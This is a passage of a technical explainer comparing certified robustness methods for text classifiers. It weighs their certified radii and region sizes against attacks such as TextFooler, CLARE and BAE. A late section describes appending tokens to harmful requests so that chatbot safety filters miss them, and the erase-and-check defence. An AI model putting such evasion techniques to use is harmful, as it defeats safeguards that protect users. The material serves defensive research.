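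With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, CluCERT's reported average radius on AG News is 3.51 words, compared with 2.78 for RanMASK and 3.08 for SelfDenoise, which the experimenters also ran on shortened texts. CluCERT still reaches 3.38 without the grouping, so most of its lead over RanMASK comes from other parts of the method, probably the synonyms. Synonyms make the copies easier to label because they preserve much of the hidden words' meaning, but they also carry the attacker's changes into copies that the proof treats as unaffected.

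## Can radii from different methods be put on one scale?

Some radii can be compared without a common scale because one certified region lies inside another. Suppose two methods split the Norvik item into the same 40 words. A text with three substituted words is within three edits of the original, so an edit-distance certificate with radius three covers every text that a substitution certificate with radius three covers. The substitution certificate also covers every text that a synonym certificate for three words covers, whatever the synonym list, provided each synonym is a single word that replaces a single word.

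The converses are false. No substitution certificate, whatever its radius, covers "rose by four percent", and a synonym certificate for all 40 words does not cover replacing "company" with "charity".

Containment also applies to whole test sets. If CERT-ED certifies 60 percent of the texts for three edits, it certifies at least 60 percent for three substitutions. So when CERT-ED's certified accuracy at a given radius is higher than RanMASK's, it is also higher against an attacker who only substitutes words.

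When RanMASK has the larger radius, which method gives the stronger guarantee depends on the attacker. On AG News with a noise rate of 90 percent, RanMASK's median radius is four and CERT-ED's is three. CERT-ED's formula gives the same radius for substitutions alone as for substitutions, insertions and deletions together. RanMASK therefore gives the stronger guarantee against an attacker who only substitutes words, but no guarantee against one who inserts a word.

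### Regions that only overlap

If 20 words in a 43-word news item have eight listed synonyms each and the others have none, a SAFER certificate covers 9²⁰ versions of the item, or about 10¹⁹, because each of the 20 words has nine possible forms. For the same item, a RanMASK certificate with radius five covers about 3 × 10²⁹ texts if the attacker picks words from a vocabulary of 50,265.

The second region, RanMASK's, is about 25 billion times as large as SAFER's, but the two share only the texts with at most five listed swaps, about 530 million of them. RanMASK's certificate therefore covers one in 23 billion of the texts that SAFER's covers. An attacker can escape RanMASK's region by swapping six or more words for listed synonyms, and SAFER's by using one unlisted word.

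### Counting the texts in a region

Huang and colleagues agree that the radii of CERT-ED and RanMASK are not comparable, and they compare the number of texts in each region instead. They call this number the certified cardinality, by analogy with the certified volume that researchers use for images. For a substitution certificate with radius *r* on a text of *n* words, with a vocabulary of *V* words, it is the sum of

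*C*(*n*, *i*) × (*V* − 1)^*i*

over all *i* from 0 to *r*. The first factor counts the ways to choose *i* positions, and the second counts the ways to fill them with other words. The term for *i* = *r* makes up nearly the whole sum.

With 38 words, a radius of two and a vocabulary of 50,265, this gives 703 × 50,264², or about 10^12.25. The exponent matches the median that Huang and colleagues report for RanMASK on AG News at 80 percent masking, where the median radius is two and the average text has 37.8 words.

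An exact count is harder for edit distance because different edits can produce the same text. Deleting either word of "very very" leaves "very". Huang and colleagues therefore use a lower bound, based on a proof that a text repeating a single word has the fewest neighbours. For such a text, the edit region with radius *r* contains roughly *r* + 1 times as many texts as the substitution region, because it contains about as many texts as the substitution region at each length from *n* to *n* + *r* words.

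Their main results are medians over the full test sets. "Log size" is the power of ten of the certified cardinality:

| Collection | Noise rate | RanMASK radius | RanMASK log size | CERT-ED radius | CERT-ED log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 2 | 12.25 | 2 | 12.65 |
| IMDB | 90% | 2 | 14.02 | 2 | 14.49 |
| Spam-assassin | 90% | 6 | 37.49 | 6 | 38.66 |
| LUN | 90% | 6 | 34.51 | 6 | 37.94 |
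| SatNews | 95% | 7 | 47.09 | 8 | 54.76 |

On IMDB, the sizes differ by a factor of three (10^0.47), which is *r* + 1 for a radius of two. CERT-ED's lead therefore comes from also covering reviews that are one or two words longer, and it isn't evidence that CERT-ED's votes are more stable.

On SatNews, the difference is 7.67 powers of ten. The eighth changed word accounts for about 6.3, with 4.7 from the choice of word and 1.6 from its position. The extra lengths add almost 1.0, and the remaining 0.4 comes from CERT-ED's median falling on a somewhat longer article. The same ranking follows from containment without counting, because a radius of eight arbitrary edits includes all changes of up to eight substitutions, and RanMASK's median is seven.

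The lower bound puts CERT-ED at a slight disadvantage. Huang and colleagues estimate that the bound is typically too low by about a factor of ten. A rough count supports this estimate. In a text with few repeated words, each of the *r* new words can either replace an old word or stand beside one, which gives a factor of 2^*r* instead of *r* + 1. For a radius of six, that is 64 instead of 7.

The table's comparison also depends on the noise rate shown for each collection. Huang and colleagues write that CERT-ED "dominates RanMASK across all datasets" in cardinality, but on AG News this holds only at a noise rate of 80 percent. At 90 percent, RanMASK has a log size of 22.91, compared with 18.65 for CERT-ED, and is also slightly more accurate on unaltered texts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mixed results on AG News in their appendix.

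### How much a power of ten is worth

A log size is easier to judge when converted back into a number of words. Each further substitution adds 4.7 powers of ten for the choice of word, plus one or two for the choice of position. Huang and colleagues report that on SatNews, CERT-ED certifies regions up to 10¹⁰ times larger than RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy, which by this count is an advantage of less than two words. For AdaptDel, they report gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in median cardinality, which is about five more words in a text of a few hundred.

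The conversion also shows that RanMASK's lead on AG News comes from the shorter texts. In the shortest quarter of the texts, at a noise rate of 90 percent, the median log sizes are 17.71 for RanMASK and 12.60 for CERT-ED, or three words and two words. In the longest quarter they are 24.17 and 24.72, or four words each. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking does better on short texts because it preserves their length and the positions of the remaining words.

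Most of the texts in these counts are gibberish. Of the texts within five substitutions of the 43-word item, only about one in 6 × 10²⁰ consists entirely of original words and listed synonyms. If a method lost all protection against synonym swaps but gained protection against one more random string, its cardinality would rise.

Cardinality gives deletions very little weight. Deleting up to five words from the Norvik item produces at most 760,099 different texts, while replacing a single word produces about two million. Protection against one substitution therefore ranks above protection against any five deletions, even though five deletions could remove every word that identifies the topic.

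The vocabulary size can change a ranking. Huang and colleagues use 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's subword vocabulary, but their edits replace whole words, and the certificates hold for any string the attacker writes. For the 43-word item, a substitution radius of three gives 10^18.2 texts with this vocabulary, fewer than the 10^19.1 in the synonym region. With a vocabulary of one million words, it gives 10^22.1, which reverses the ranking.

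The length of the text can also change which region is larger. Synonym regions grow exponentially with the number of changeable words, while a substitution region with a fixed radius grows much more slowly. Under the synonym list of Jia and colleagues, film reviews have a median of 10³¹ permitted versions, far more than the 10^14.02 that RanMASK certifies on IMDB. In the 43-word item, a substitution radius of five gives the larger region, by a factor of 10^10. Length also affects comparisons between substitution certificates, since six changes in a 36-word text and five changes in a 415-word text both give about 10^34.5 texts.

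Regions of equal cardinality can also protect against different edits. On Spam-assassin at a noise rate of 95 percent, RanMASK has a log cardinality of 67.06 and a median radius of 11, while CERT-ED has 67.04 and 10. An e-mail with 11 substituted words lies inside a RanMASK region of radius 11 but outside a CERT-ED region of radius 10, and an e-mail with one inserted word lies only in the CERT-ED region.

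Cardinality can still separate methods whose median radii tie. On LUN, both medians are six, the largest possible radius at 90 percent noise, but the log sizes differ by 3.4. The extra lengths in the edit region explain only about 0.8 of the 3.4. Most of the rest arises because RanMASK reaches six on fewer articles, so its median by size falls on a smaller region. The share of texts certified at radius six would show this directly, without requiring a vocabulary.

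### What else has to match

Even two radii in the same unit are comparable only if the experiments are similar. Huang and colleagues took some care over this. They used the same RoBERTa model, training procedure and division into words for both methods, and certified the same test texts with the same number of copies. They also compared the methods at equal noise rates, but a masking rate of 95 percent and a deletion rate of 95 percent need not cost the same accuracy. On SatNews the results were:

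| Noise rate | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK radius | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.10% | 2 | 95.60% | 2 |
| 90% | 92.09% | 4 | 93.18% | 5 |
| 95% | 90.10% | 7 | 92.07% | 8 |

At equal noise rates, the median radii differ by at most one word. But CERT-ED at a 95 percent noise rate is about as accurate on unaltered texts as RanMASK at 90 percent, and its median radius is eight words instead of four. Comparing these two rows is more useful for a developer who can accept only a certain loss of accuracy.

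Ignoring accuracy can make a useless classifier look robust. RanMASK's median radius on IMDB is two at both 90 and 95 percent masking, but its accuracy is 86.87 percent at 90 percent masking and 50.00 percent at 95, the same as giving every review one label. With half the reviews misclassified, the median falls exactly between the failures and the successes. The reported radius of 2 and log size of 9.40 are consistent with averaging a failure, counted as zero, and a four-word review with a radius of four, so they don't describe a typical review.

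The number of copies and the confidence level also affect the radius. CERT-ED and RanMASK both used 4,000 copies and 95 percent confidence, while Text-CRS used 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent. Suppose that, at a deletion rate of 90 percent, the classifier labels 86 percent of 4,000 copies of the Norvik item as business and gives the rest one other label. At 95 percent confidence, the lower bound on the business share is about 85 percent and the radius is four edits. At 99.9 percent confidence, the bound falls to about 84.3 percent, just below the 84.4 percent needed for four edits, so the radius is three.

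The effect is larger for radii that keep growing as the vote approaches unanimity. With a list of 50 synonyms, Text-CRS can certify at most 89 places from 100,000 unanimous copies at 99.9 percent confidence. With 4,000 unanimous copies at 95 percent confidence, the limit for the same classifier would be 65.

Comparisons also depend on the test texts. Zhang and colleagues certify 500 texts per collection, so a certified accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Collections with the same name can also differ. Zhang and colleagues' Amazon reviews have two labels, positive and negative, while Ye and colleagues' have five. SAFER's certified accuracy on "Amazon" is between 80 and 91 percent in the first paper and 24.92 percent in the second.

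How a method splits text into words affects both the radius and the containment argument. The average AG News text has 43 words according to Zhang and colleagues and 37.8 according to Huang and colleagues, probably because they split the texts differently. If one method splits only at spaces and another treats punctuation marks as separate words, changing "spring." to "autumn!" is one edit for the first and two for the second. An edit-distance radius of one then covers the changed text under the first method but not under the second.

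### How Text-CRS compares itself with SAFER and CISS

Zhang and colleagues compare Text-CRS with both methods on synonym swaps. They gave SAFER the same synonym sets and noise parameters, and tested CISS only with BERT because its code supports no other model. The certified accuracies with BERT were:

| Collection | Noise level | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Low | 92.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
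| AG News | High | 87.2% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Amazon | Low | 90.2% | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| Amazon | High | 86.2% | 83.2% | 87.6% |
| IMDB | Low | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | High | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

They write that Text-CRS is more accurate than both SAFER and CISS "in all the settings", but CISS leads by 5.2 points in the last row, and SAFER leads by 0.2 points, or one text in 500, on Amazon with the simpler LSTM network at low noise. Text-CRS leads in the other settings, though some of its leads are small, such as the 0.8 points, or four texts, over SAFER in the first row.

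The three columns may not refer to the same region. As Ye and colleagues define it, a SAFER certificate covers every combination of listed swaps, and CISS is meant to do the same. Text-CRS counts a text as certified when the lower bound on the leading vote share exceeds one half, however small the radius. With a list of 50 synonyms and a vote of 52 to 48 percent, the radius is 0.4 places. Replacing one word with its closest synonym is a change of one place, so this certificate covers only the original text.

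To match SAFER's region for the 43-word item, Text-CRS would have to cover moving 20 words by eight places each, or 160 places in total. This is impossible with a list of 50, where the limit is 89 places. With a list of 250, it would require a vote share of about 98 percent.

If both methods use the same synonym lists, SAFER's region contains every region Text-CRS can certify, whatever its radius. A text that SAFER certifies therefore has at least as strong a guarantee against listed swaps as any Text-CRS can give. A certified accuracy of 92.8 percent over smaller regions of unstated size is not better than 92.0 percent over the full region.

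Zhang and colleagues do not state which criterion they applied to SAFER, and they may have required only a majority vote there too. The IMDB results are weak evidence for this. SAFER's figure falls from 86.4 to 82.8 to 75.8 percent as the lists grow from 50 to 100 to 250 words. In Ye and colleagues' own test with a CNN, accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell over this range, but certified accuracy rose at first. If a majority was enough for both methods, the comparison is fairer, but it mainly measures accuracy on unaltered texts.

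*Text-CRS* also claims in its introduction an average certified accuracy of 81.7 percent, "a 64% improvement" over earlier methods. This average covers five attacks, only one of which, TextFooler, swaps synonyms. SAFER scores 86.5 percent against TextFooler and is counted as zero against the other four because it has no certificate for them. Its average is therefore 17.3 percent, and the improvement is 64 percentage points. Against TextFooler alone, Text-CRS scores 88.0 percent, 1.5 points higher than SAFER.

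The zeros correctly describe what SAFER can certify, but the size of the improvement depends on how many insertion, deletion and reordering attacks the experimenters include. On the same five attacks, SAFER labelled an average of 76.2 percent of the altered texts correctly, counting its certified result for TextFooler.

### One agreed set of edits

A fairer comparison would fix a set of edits and check, for each test text, whether each method's certificate covers all of them. This check works whatever unit a method uses for its radius. The share of test texts that are correctly labelled and have certificates covering the whole set then measures the same thing for every method.

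For the 43-word item, the formulas give the vote share that each method would need. The table assumes exact vote shares, two competing labels, a noise rate of 90 percent for RanMASK and CERT-ED, an overlap of 0.97 for SAFER and a list of 250 synonyms for Text-CRS. It takes the Text-CRS formula at face value, although its proof may need a further condition:

| Edits to cover | RanMASK | CERT-ED | SAFER | Text-CRS (synonyms) |
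|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 listed swaps | 76% | 77% | 59% | 69% |
| All 20 listed swaps | impossible | impossible | 96% | 98% |
| Any 3 substitutions | 76% | 77% | impossible | impossible |
| 1 inserted word | impossible | 55% | impossible | impossible |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because each refers to a different kind of random copy. SAFER's 59 percent is a share of the vote over copies in which synonyms may replace any of the 20 changeable words, while CERT-ED's 77 percent is a share of the vote over copies with about four words left. To compare the methods, one would count the test texts that reach the required share in each column.

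RanMASK and CERT-ED need the same vote share for three listed swaps as for three arbitrary ones, because their proofs don't use the list. Text-CRS's certificate for insertions applies to a separately trained classifier. A developer who wants protection against both swaps and insertions can't combine the two certificates, because only one of the classifiers gives the final label.

Published comparisons sometimes fill in one row of such a table. Ye and colleagues tested SAFER and two interval methods against all swaps from one list, and *CERT-ED* lets readers compare RanMASK and CERT-ED on the third row at several radii. Readers could fill in more rows without new certificates if papers published the noise settings and the vote shares for each test text. They could then compute the result for any set of edits that the formulas can express.

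## How many words do real attacks change?

Whether a radius of four words is large depends partly on how many words attackers change. Most published attack programs follow a similar procedure, estimating which words matter most to the classifier's answer, altering them one at a time, and stopping when the label flips. They differ in the alterations they try. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, swaps words for others with similar word vectors. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses BERT to insert new words as well as replace existing ones. CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), replaces words, inserts words and merges two neighbouring words into one.

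### Counts from undefended classifiers

The table gives the average share of words that three of these attacks changed when run against BERT without any defence. For AG News and IMDB, it also gives a rough number of words, which is the share multiplied by the average text length. The certified radii for these two collections are medians at a noise rate of 90 percent.

| Collection | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CLARE | Median certified radius |
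|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.0%, about 9.5 words | 15.4%, about 6.6 words | 6.1%, about 2.8 words | RanMASK 4, CERT-ED 3 |
| IMDB | 6.1%, about 13 words | 4.4%, about 9.5 words | not tested | RanMASK 2, CERT-ED 2 |
| SST-2 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 7.5% | RanMASK 2 as reported, probably 1 |

On IMDB, the attacks change several times as many words as the certificates cover. On AG News, whether the certificates cover enough words depends on the attack. CLARE counts each replacement or insertion as one change. It counts a merge as one change if one of the two words is kept, and as two if a new word replaces both. Edit distance gives the same totals, so an average CLARE attack on AG News is just within CERT-ED's median radius. RanMASK's radius of four covers such an attack only if the text's length and word positions stay the same.

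Insertions are common enough to matter. Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked BERT on MR, a collection of film-review sentences, first by only replacing words and then by either replacing or inserting at each word. For 24.3 percent of the test sentences, the attack succeeded only when it could insert words.

The word counts are approximate, because multiplying the average share of words changed by the average text length gives too high a number if an attack changes a smaller share of long texts than of short ones. This may be why Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler changed ten words or fewer per IMDB review, although 6.1 percent of 215 words is 13. The SST-2 shares can't be converted to word counts. The CLARE experiments list an average length of 10 words for SST-2, and 7.5 percent of that is less than one word, but every successful attack changes at least one, so the attacked sentences must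 have been longer on average. On the MR sentences, which average 20 words, TextFooler changed 16.7 percent, or about three words.

The same attack can also change very different percentages of words in different experiments. BERT-Attack changed 15.4 percent of the words on AG News in its developers' own test, but 7.9 percent in the CLARE experiments. It succeeded less often in the CLARE experiments, on 63 percent of the texts compared with about 89 percent. CLARE's averages include only successful attacks, so texts that would have needed many changes may have been left out. This can't be the whole explanation, because TextFooler's success rate fell by a similar amount while its share of changed words rose slightly, from 22.0 to 23.3 percent.

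Later attacks tend to need to change fewer words, since their developers try to keep the number low. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) reports changing a smaller share of words than BERT-Attack in every comparison. How many words an attack changes therefore depends on how good its search is as well as on how fragile the classifier is.

### Why these counts can't be subtracted from a radius

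For a given classifier and text, there is a smallest number of edits that flips the label. A certificate gives a lower limit on this number, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. For example, if a smoothed classifier has a certified radius of three for the Norvik item, three or fewer edits cannot flip its label. If an attack flips the label with nine edits, the smallest number is between four and nine.

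The counts in the table are upper limits for ordinary BERT, while the radii are lower limits for smoothed classifiers. An attack on a smoothed classifier has to leave the certified region, so it may need many more edits than an attack on BERT. Even a defence without a certificate can raise the count. *BERT-ATTACK* reports that retraining BERT on attacked examples from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, raised accuracy under attack from 7.9 to 23.1 percent and the share of changed words from 8.8 to 10.5 percent.

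The counts on undefended models are directly relevant in one case, the transfer attack. Here an attacker who can't query the smoothed classifier prepares text against an ordinary model and hopes that it fools the smoothed one too. If the text differs from the original by three edits and the original has a certified radius of three, the attack is certain to fail.

The damage also depends heavily on which words an attack changes. Jin and colleagues ran a version of TextFooler that replaced the same share of words as the original but picked them at random. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 80.8 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the program picked the most important words. A certificate has to hold for the worst choice of words, so its radius will be small compared with the number of random errors a classifier tolerates.

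### Accuracy when the target is a smoothed classifier

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues ran five attacks directly against smoothed classifiers with a noise rate of 90 percent. BAE-I is the version of BAE that only inserts words, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test texts that each classifier still labelled correctly:

| Collection | Classifier | No attack | CLARE | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
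|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Undefended | 94.5 | 29.5 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 43.5 |
| AG News | RanMASK | 91.7 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 47.7 |
| AG News | CERT-ED | 92.0 | 67.9 | 78.1 | 54.4 | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| IMDB | Undefended | 94.8 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 30.0 |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 86.9 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 45.9 |
| IMDB | CERT-ED | 87.9 | 82.3 | 71.1 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 49.9 |

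Smoothing helps a great deal in practice. Under TextFooler's attacks on IMDB, the undefended classifier is 8 percent accurate, and both smoothed classifiers are more than 50 percent accurate.

Almost none of this accuracy is proven against an attacker with as much freedom as TextFooler, which can keep replacing words until the label flips or it runs out of substitutes. On undefended BERT, it changed about 13 words per review. At a noise rate of 90 percent, neither method can certify more than six changed words, and both have a median radius of two on IMDB. The 54.0 percent for CERT-ED is the accuracy measured against one particular attack program.

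For attacks that insert words, measured accuracy can differ greatly from proven coverage. No RanMASK certificate covers an inserted word, yet RanMASK is more accurate than CERT-ED under both CLARE and BAE-I on these two collections. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacks being able to make more attempts against CERT-ED.

Part of the gap between proven and measured accuracy comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions. The attacks are also much weaker than the attacker in the proof, because they use only substitutes that pass filters for similar meaning or fluent wording, and they change words one at a time without searching all combinations.

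### Attacks that cannot see their progress

These programs need the classifier's confidence score. If an altered word lowers the score of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.93, the program keeps the change and searches for another. A smoothed classifier that counts votes often doesn't register such small changes. In the attack tests, each prediction used 100 random copies. If all 100 votes are for business both before and after a change, the program has no way to measure whether the change brought the text closer to being misclassified.

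Zeng and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the vote with an average of the base classifier's raw scores, which reveals small shifts. With RoBERTa as the base model on AG News, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 55.1 percent with votes and 42.7 percent with averaged scores. They also compared several classifiers based on BERT, which had 5.6 percent accuracy under the same attack when undefended:

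| Classifier on AG News | Accuracy under TextFooler, votes | Accuracy under TextFooler, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% masking | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 51.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 percent masking, a changed word appears in about 95 percent of the copies, so no certificate is possible for even a single word. With votes, this classifier still looks clearly more robust than the one with 90 percent masking, which can certify several words. This is because light masking leaves the copies so similar that nearly all of them get the same vote, and the attack gets stuck. With averaged scores, the classifier with 90 percent masking looks more robust.

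Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaged scores for testing defences. The 42.7 percent figure suggests that some of the 55.1 percent depends on the attacker having little information about the classifier. But it is not the certified classifier's accuracy under a stronger attack, because the certificate applies only to the vote. An attacker with a better search method, or one designed to work from labels alone, might do more damage.

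Random sampling can also help the attacker. Suppose an altered text has a true vote share of 55 percent for business and 45 percent for one other label. About 13 percent of samples of 100 copies will contain fewer than 50 votes for business. An attack that makes hundreds of attempts can therefore succeed by drawing such a sample, even inside the certified region. The certificate still holds, because it concerns the true vote share.

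### Time and query limits

Attacking a smoothed classifier is slow. TextFooler queried the undefended BERT model 357 times per AG News item and 1,134 times per IMDB review on average. With 100 copies per query, the same number of queries would require about 36,000 and 113,000 runs of the base classifier. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. They also limited CLARE to 10,000 queries per text.

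These limits affect the comparison between the two defences. CERT-ED processes texts about three times as fast as RanMASK because deletion shortens them. An attack can therefore try more edits against CERT-ED in ten minutes. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. RanMASK may do better under CLARE because it is slower.

The limits matter most for long texts. On SatNews, the collection with the longest texts, every CLARE attack on the two smoothed classifiers ran out of time. Their accuracies under CLARE are therefore the same as without an attack, 91.2 and 93.2 percent, and don't measure how the classifiers would fare against an attacker with more time. Even the undefended classifier kept 50.3 percent accuracy on IMDB under CLARE, compared with 8.0 percent under TextFooler, although CLARE was the more successful attack on the shorter texts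 that its developers used.

Results for the same defence also vary between experiments. RanMASK's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler is 55.1 percent in Zeng and colleagues' experiments and 48.5 percent in Huang and colleagues', although both used the same masking rate, 100 copies and a RoBERTa base model. CERT-ED's 56.1 percent is one point above the first figure and nearly eight above the second. On IMDB, CERT-ED's lead under TextFooler is one point, or ten texts out of 1,000, which is within the margin of error.

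### Which edits do readers notice?

Attack developers usually require that a human reader would still give the altered text its original label. Several of them tested this by asking people to label both versions. The table gives the share of labels that matched the official one:

| Attack | Texts | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB reviews | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI sentence pairs | 90% | 70% |
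| BAE, replacing words | Three sentiment collections | 90–96% | 84–85% |
| TextFooler | The same three collections | 90–96% | 79–83% |
| TextFooler | AG News | 71% | 70% |
| CLARE | AG News | 71% | 68% |

People labelled most altered texts correctly, but often fewer than before the attack. People would therefore also have made some of the classifiers' errors on these texts. The small drops on AG News are hard to interpret, because the crowd workers disagreed with the official label on 29 percent of the news items even without an attack. The CLARE paper attributes this disagreement to overlapping topics such as business and technology.

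TextFooler's developers reported more favourable results. Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to label 100 altered sentences from MR along with the originals. The labels of the two versions agreed in 92 percent of cases, so the labellers' accuracy could have fallen by at most eight percentage points. When Garg and Ramakrishnan tested TextFooler with three annotators on each of three collections, the annotators' accuracy fell by between 7 and 17 points. The attacked models and the texts differed, so both results may be right, but neither test is large enough to settle how well TextFooler preserves a label.

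A reader can also assign the right label and still notice that something is wrong. TextFooler changed a restaurant review to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". The praise is still clear, but few people would write this. Garg and Ramakrishnan had annotators rate texts from 1 to 5 on how grammatical they were and how likely they were to come from the original collection. On two of the collections, unaltered texts averaged about 4.3, while TextFooler's averaged 3.2 and 3.4. Texts in which BAE had replaced words averaged 3.9 on both. Allowing BAE to insert words as well lowered the scores to between 3.7 and 3.8.

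Automatic measures of similarity would have ranked these altered texts in the wrong order. Most attacks use a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector, and reject altered texts whose vector is too far from the original's. By this measure, texts with both replacements and insertions were closer to the originals than texts with replacements alone, but the annotators found the texts with insertions less natural.

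In the CLARE experiments, crowd workers compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of the same news items. They judged CLARE's closer in meaning in 56 percent of cases and TextFooler's in 16 percent, but they had been told to ignore differences in names and numbers. CLARE mostly alters nouns, which made up 64 percent of the words it replaced on AG News. In a baseball report, for example, it changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". The judges had to disregard this change, even though it would matter to a reader who wants to know where the game took place.

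### ChatGPT as the judge

The Text-CRS experiments used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT in place of human judges. The experimenters asked it whether each altered text that had fooled an undefended classifier was similar in meaning to the original. The answer was yes for 73 percent of the texts on average. For texts altered by TextFooler, it was yes for 58 percent on AG News and 85 percent on IMDB. The experimenters think small changes are harder to detect in longer texts.

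They call this percentage a deception rate, but a yes is a mistake only if the meaning did change. Counting the mistakes would require human answers for the same pairs. It would also help to know how often this version of ChatGPT says yes to ordinary paraphrases and to texts with clearly different meanings. The texts had already passed a sentence encoder's similarity filter, which probably raised the rate. So the 73 percent is weak evidence about what people notice. The other 27 percent of successful attacks failed even this lenient test.

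### Attackers who do not need to hide

Huang and colleagues point out that attackers may have little reason to target a classifier of news topics or film reviews. They added datasets of spam and unreliable news, following a recommendation by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), who ask in their paper's title why adversarial edits should be imperceptible.

Spammers seem to have little reason to limit how many words they change. The recipient never sees an "original" message to compare with the altered one. The message needs to pass the filter and persuade a few recipients to click on a link, and odd wording, misspellings or an irrelevant paragraph at the end may not prevent that. Spammers also write the message themselves, so they can change any number of words with little effort.

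Other attackers do have to be careful. Someone who tampers with another person's document may be caught if a reader compares the versions, and a fraudulent bank message won't work if it reads like gibberish. But even these attackers need the text to serve their purpose, which is different from needing it to stay close to an earlier text.

Attacks become easier when the changed text doesn't have to keep a similar meaning or read fluently. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter, the share of words it changed on IMDB fell from 6.1 to 4.0 percent, or from about 13 words to 9. When CLARE's developers dropped the condition that a new word must be likely in its context, the attack's success rate on AG News rose from 79.1 to 95.7 percent, and it still changed less than 7 percent of the words.

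This weakens the case for synonym lists, because a spammer has no reason to stay within them. It supports certificates that allow any replacement, and it makes the gibberish in their certified regions more relevant. But it weakens the case for limiting the number of edits too. If the altered text doesn't have to pass for the original, an attacker can change 50 words as easily as five. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may choose to make many edits.

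CERT-ED's certificate for an unaltered e-mail covers only a few inserted words. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, at least half of the Spam-assassin e-mails have a radius of six edits, so inserting any six words doesn't change their correct label. With seven inserted words, more than half of the altered e-mail's copies contain at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote on the original can't certify the label. At a rate of 95 percent, the limit is 13 words. A spammer who pastes in a page from a novel exceeds either limit. The larger radius for an attacker who only inserts words doesn't help, because it requires a clear lead in the vote on the received message, and the inserted words may have removed that lead.

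### Paraphrases and language models

Language models have made it cheap to rewrite a whole text. Here is an invented paraphrase of the Norvik item:

> Norvik plans a second factory near Gdansk next spring to meet strong demand for its small electric vans. The carmaker's stock gained four percent on Tuesday after it announced higher quarterly profits.

It still has nearly the same content and clearly belongs under business. But reversing the order of two clauses makes the edit distance very large. At most nine words of the original appear in the new version in the same order, so turning one text into the other takes at least 31 word edits. To certify 31 edits, CERT-ED would need a deletion rate of about 97.8 percent, which would leave an average of less than one word of the Norvik item in each copy.

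Smoothing a large language model does not by itself give a certified radius large enough to cover such changes. CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, certifies ChatGPT-3.5's answers with an average radius of 1.58 words on SST-2 and 1.16 on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. RanMASK averages 1.24 and 0.80 in the same experiments. All these radii count changes to a shortened version of the text, and CluCERT's proof has the gaps already described.

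Wang and colleagues also attacked CluCERT with TextBugger, which makes small changes to characters and words, and with DeepWordBug. On AG News, TextBugger succeeded on 29.8 percent of texts against CluCERT and 47.1 percent against RanMASK. These tests used Vicuna, an openly available language model, while the certificates are for ChatGPT-3.5, so together the results don't show how much a given model withstands beyond its certified radius.

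### Certificates for added tokens

Some attacks on chatbots leave a harmful request intact and add text to it so that a safety filter no longer flags it as harmful. In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It applies the filter to the full prompt and to many shortened versions with some tokens erased. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

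Suppose a harmful request has 40 tokens and an attacker appends 20 more. The procedure erases one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20, which leaves the original request. If the filter flags that request, the attack fails, whatever the 20 added tokens were. The proof uses no random copies or vote, so the certificate has no confidence level if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text.

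A limit of 20 added tokens can mean very different things depending on where the attacker may put them. For the 60-token prompt, the number of shortened versions to check is:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Shortened versions |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 20 |
| In one block, anywhere | 1,010 |
| Scattered through the prompt | more than 10¹⁵ |

The last case is far too large to check, so a practical limit for scattered tokens must be much smaller. Even three require checking about 36,000 versions.

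The developer chooses the limit for erase-and-check in advance, whereas a smoothing radius depends on the vote on each text. If the filter recognises 95 percent of unaltered harmful requests, at least 95 percent are certified, whether the limit is 20 appended tokens or 200. A higher limit takes more computation. It also causes more false alarms, because erasing words can make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, erasing the last words of "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" can leave "How do I kill".

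The certificate guarantees that the system still rejects a recognisable harmful request after someone adds tokens to it, but it does not protect harmless prompts from being rejected. It applies only if the original request still appears word for word among the added tokens, because if the attacker replaces even one word of the request, no shortened version of the prompt matches the original.

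## When does changing a few words change the right answer?

A certified radius can be too large, even though attacks often change more words than a certificate covers. Suppose the right label for a text *x* is *y*, but a text *x′* at distance *m* from *x* has a different right label. If a classifier labels *x* correctly with a certified radius of *m* or more, it must also give *x′* the label *y*, so the certificate for *x* proves that the classifier gets *x′* wrong. This holds for any kind of certificate, with or without smoothing.

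### One word in a film review

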